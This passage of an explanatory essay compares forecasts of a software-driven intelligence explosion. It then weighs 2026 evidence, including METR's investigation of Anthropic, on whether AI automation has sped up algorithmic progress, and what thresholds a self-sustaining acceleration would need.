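Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months of full automation, provided that no other bottleneck appears. Efficiency rises by about 1.1 OOMs in the first twelve months, compared with 0.8 without acceleration. Extending the same series of doublings gives five OOMs after about 18 and a half months. The first year therefore falls well short of Aschenbrenner's claim, but the twelve months beginning about half a year after full automation come close to it.

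The start is slow because the series leaves out the initial jump in the workforce. Chan and colleagues separately estimate that the automated workforce would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with this central estimate uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. If this workforce made progress eight times as fast from the first day, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the same series would reach five OOMs in a little over two months.

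Their average λ of 1.40 can't be used to calculate the jump itself, because it implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would progress about 16,000 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues describe the existing evidence as "preliminary and sometimes mixed". They conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible and consistent with that evidence, but do not estimate its probability. The tenfold figure depends on the historical returns continuing and nothing else slowing research, and they say it is unclear whether a shortage of computing power would slow it.

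### Why the forecasts differ

| Model | Main inputs | Treatment of computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Starting speed-up, r, parallel penalty, distance to the limit | Fixed, with half the weight in research | At least 3 OOMs in a year in 57% of runs, at least 10 in 18% |
| AI Futures Project | Coding labour, research taste, experiment compute | Grows, but limits the number of experiments | Superintelligence within a year of automated coding in 26% of runs |
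| Chan and colleagues | Historical estimates of λ and β | Left out | About 1.1 OOMs in the first year; ten times today's pace after 17 months |
| Ord | Length of each round of research and gain per round | Not modelled separately | No forecast; a constant tenfold speed-up gives a decade of progress a year |

The initial speed-up has the most direct effect on the first year. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast. Even with no further acceleration, an eightfold initial speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in a year, or about four orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues start at today's pace, so their calculation depends entirely on later acceleration.

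Differences in the strength of feedback matter more over time. Chan and colleagues use a high λ and keep r constant, so each doubling of efficiency takes 24% less time than the last. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the reduction starts at 3% and soon disappears as r falls. The AI Futures Project gets even weaker feedback in its median case because it counts only improvements in research taste, but it then adds the effect of more chips.

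Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws in which acceleration could continue indefinitely, regardless of how much progress occurs in the first year, so it is not comparable with any of these results.

The largest unresolved difference is over experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which sets no ceiling on the speed-up. An elasticity of 0.71, the value for manufacturing, would cap the speed-up at 5.7 with equal weights. That would rule out both their median starting speed-up of eight and Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up, unless automated researchers also learned more from each unit of computing power.

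## What automation has done to the pace of AI progress so far

These forecasts relied on guesses about how much automation would speed up research, because AI had not yet done much of it. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work inside AI companies to allow a first comparison with the timetable in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. He expected people to work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027. He gave no figure for progress itself at that stage, saying only that it would begin to accelerate gradually, but he expected it to reach 3 and then 10 times its old pace by 2028 or 2029.

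### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

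Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research AI had led. The percentages also don't measure how much human work AI has replaced. If output per engineer is 8 times as large as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the total output per engineer in 2024. Much of Claude's code must therefore be code that nobody would otherwise have written.

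AI has also begun to help with research decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. It also cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power spent running AI coders grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That increase in AI labour does not show how much faster OpenAI's research went.

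### From more code to faster research

Eight times as much code doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive, because coding is only part of the job. A July note by METR (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Its simplest formula is

researcher productivity = M^c

where M is the increase in code output and c is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and c = 0.5, productivity rises 2.8-fold. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if Claude writes longer code than a person would for the same job, and higher if AI also helps with reading, planning or analysis.

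Faster researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour half the weight in research. In that model, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast if the gain works like speeding up each researcher, or 1.4 times as fast if it works like adding more researchers.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model in October 2026 said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In its review of an earlier Anthropic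 risk report, METR (2026) similarly criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Experiments on ordinary software support this caution. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the same group now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval that also included zero. The true gain could be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

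### A near-doubling at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

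Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old rate. Overall, METR judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

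Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in a later one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

In May 2026, when the evidence for an acceleration came largely from Mythos, Todd raised the possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that larger training runs could have caused the faster rise in scores. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, but considers that percentage very uncertain.

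Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis.

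METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

Even so, the result fits the first stage of Aschenbrenner's timetable, and is at the top of its range if the speed-up in work is treated as a speed-up in progress. It also exceeds some forecasts, including Ryan Greenblatt's prediction of a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi.

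### Translating index points into algorithmic progress

A capabilities index does not isolate algorithmic efficiency. Scores also rise when a developer trains with more chips, buys better data or lets a model reason for longer before it answers. A rough conversion is still possible, because scores have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of computation, so a tenfold increase is worth

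6.5 × 2.30 = 15 points

Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, which is equivalent to roughly one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year. If half of that growth comes from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, algorithmic progress accounts for about 0.5 OOMs a year, the rate Aschenbrenner uses as his baseline.

If training computation kept growing at its old rate while Anthropic's total rate of progress nearly doubled, the rate of software progress must have more than doubled. For example, if computation and software each supplied half of the old pace, then when the total rises from 1 to 1.9, computation still supplies 0.5 and software supplies 1.4, 2.8 times its old contribution. The table applies the same calculation to METR's ranges. The results are illustrations, not METR's estimates, and they assume that Anthropic's index has the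 same scale as Epoch AI's and that Anthropic's earlier progress matched the public trend.

| Total progress, relative to the old pace | Software progress, relative to the old pace | Software OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (bottom of METR's overall range) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the confidence interval) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 4.6 | 2.3 |
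| 3.0 (top of METR's overall range) | 5.0 | 2.5 |

If AI caused 80% of the central increase, it made software progress about 2.4 times as fast, well above the 1.4 to 1.7 times that the growth in code output would suggest. AI may be helping with much more than coding, or labour may matter more in research than Davidson and Houlden assume. The index may also overstate the real improvement. On any of these figures, Anthropic remains far from Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude a year, which would raise the index by about 75 points from algorithms alone.

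Progress has also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted best on three of four capability measures. Scores for reasoning models jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast. The change coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, so Epoch AI can't attribute it to any one cause. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. A near-doubling in 2026 could likewise reflect a new training method that people discovered, so METR's 80% share matters as much as its 1.9, though the evidence for that share is harder to inspect than the scores.

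### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A laboratory can work twice as fast as before without entering a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition for one as a product of three elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

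The first term, r, is the returns to research effort. The paper sets it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The third term is 6.5 index points per log point, so the second term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The paper's threshold is therefore 15% more research effort per index point, compared with the 9% it estimates so far.

The paper therefore concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", but Chan and colleagues, citing the same work, say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

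The October polls don't clearly show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 15% per point. Even if staff really did become twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model, that gain would reach 15% per point only if the two models were less than about five points apart, or roughly two months of progress at Anthropic's new pace. Research effort would also have risen by less than staff productivity, because it depends on experiments as well.

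The threshold may have changed. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing power that runs AI coders implies that research inputs are growing faster than the paper assumed. If they grew twice as fast in log terms while efficiency growth stayed the same, r would fall to 0.5 and each index point would have to add about 30%. METR's evidence suggests that efficiency growth has also increased, at least at Anthropic, which would raise r again.

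Two of the paper's authors, in a note published by METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They name several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later investigation of Anthropic found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

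### Disagreement over the public record

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his reasons:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should speed it up by less.
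- Faster progress will therefore require exponentially more computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

In the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because AI can contribute to its own development without visibly steepening the overall trend. Naam's last point was also reasonable on public evidence, and thezvi accepts that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores of the unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain for Anthropic, but nobody has published a comparable investigation of another company.

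Work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas supports Naam's argument about resources. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, the present speed-up could continue only while companies kept raising their spending, whereas Aschenbrenner's scenario needs automated labour to grow mainly through better software.

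### Why a small speed-up could come before a large one

Aschenbrenner expected little acceleration from anything short of full automation, because the tasks still done by people would limit the overall pace. On Anthropic's figures, if AI instantly did 26% of the research work people used to do, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast with AI's help. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI contributes mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously.

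The same formula implies much larger gains later. If AI did the automated work ten times as fast as people, and people did the rest at their current speed, research would be 1.3 times as fast with 26% of the work automated and 5.3 times as fast with 90% automated. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects a similarly sudden change. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems.

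Early gains could instead overstate later ones. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, AI agents take the low-hanging fruit first. If agents have so far found the easy optimisations, such as faster code for running models, progress could slow again once these run out, even as AI does a growing share of the work.

If human bottlenecks are limiting AI progress, the pace should rise steeply as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Suppose AI came to do 90% of the research with only high-level supervision, but software progress stayed near its present rate. Limited experiment compute or a shortage of good ideas would then be a better explanation than the remaining human work, unless companies had deliberately slowed down, as Amodei has urged them to do.

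AI's share of the work is a poor measure for this test, because a laboratory can raise it by having agents do many extra tasks of little value. Human hours per successful improvement would be a better measure. If those hours fell by 90% and improvements arrived no faster, people would not be the bottleneck. Records of how researchers spend their time could help identify what is. Finished experiments should be waiting for review if the laboratory is short of human judgement, and approved experiments should be waiting to run if it is short of chips.
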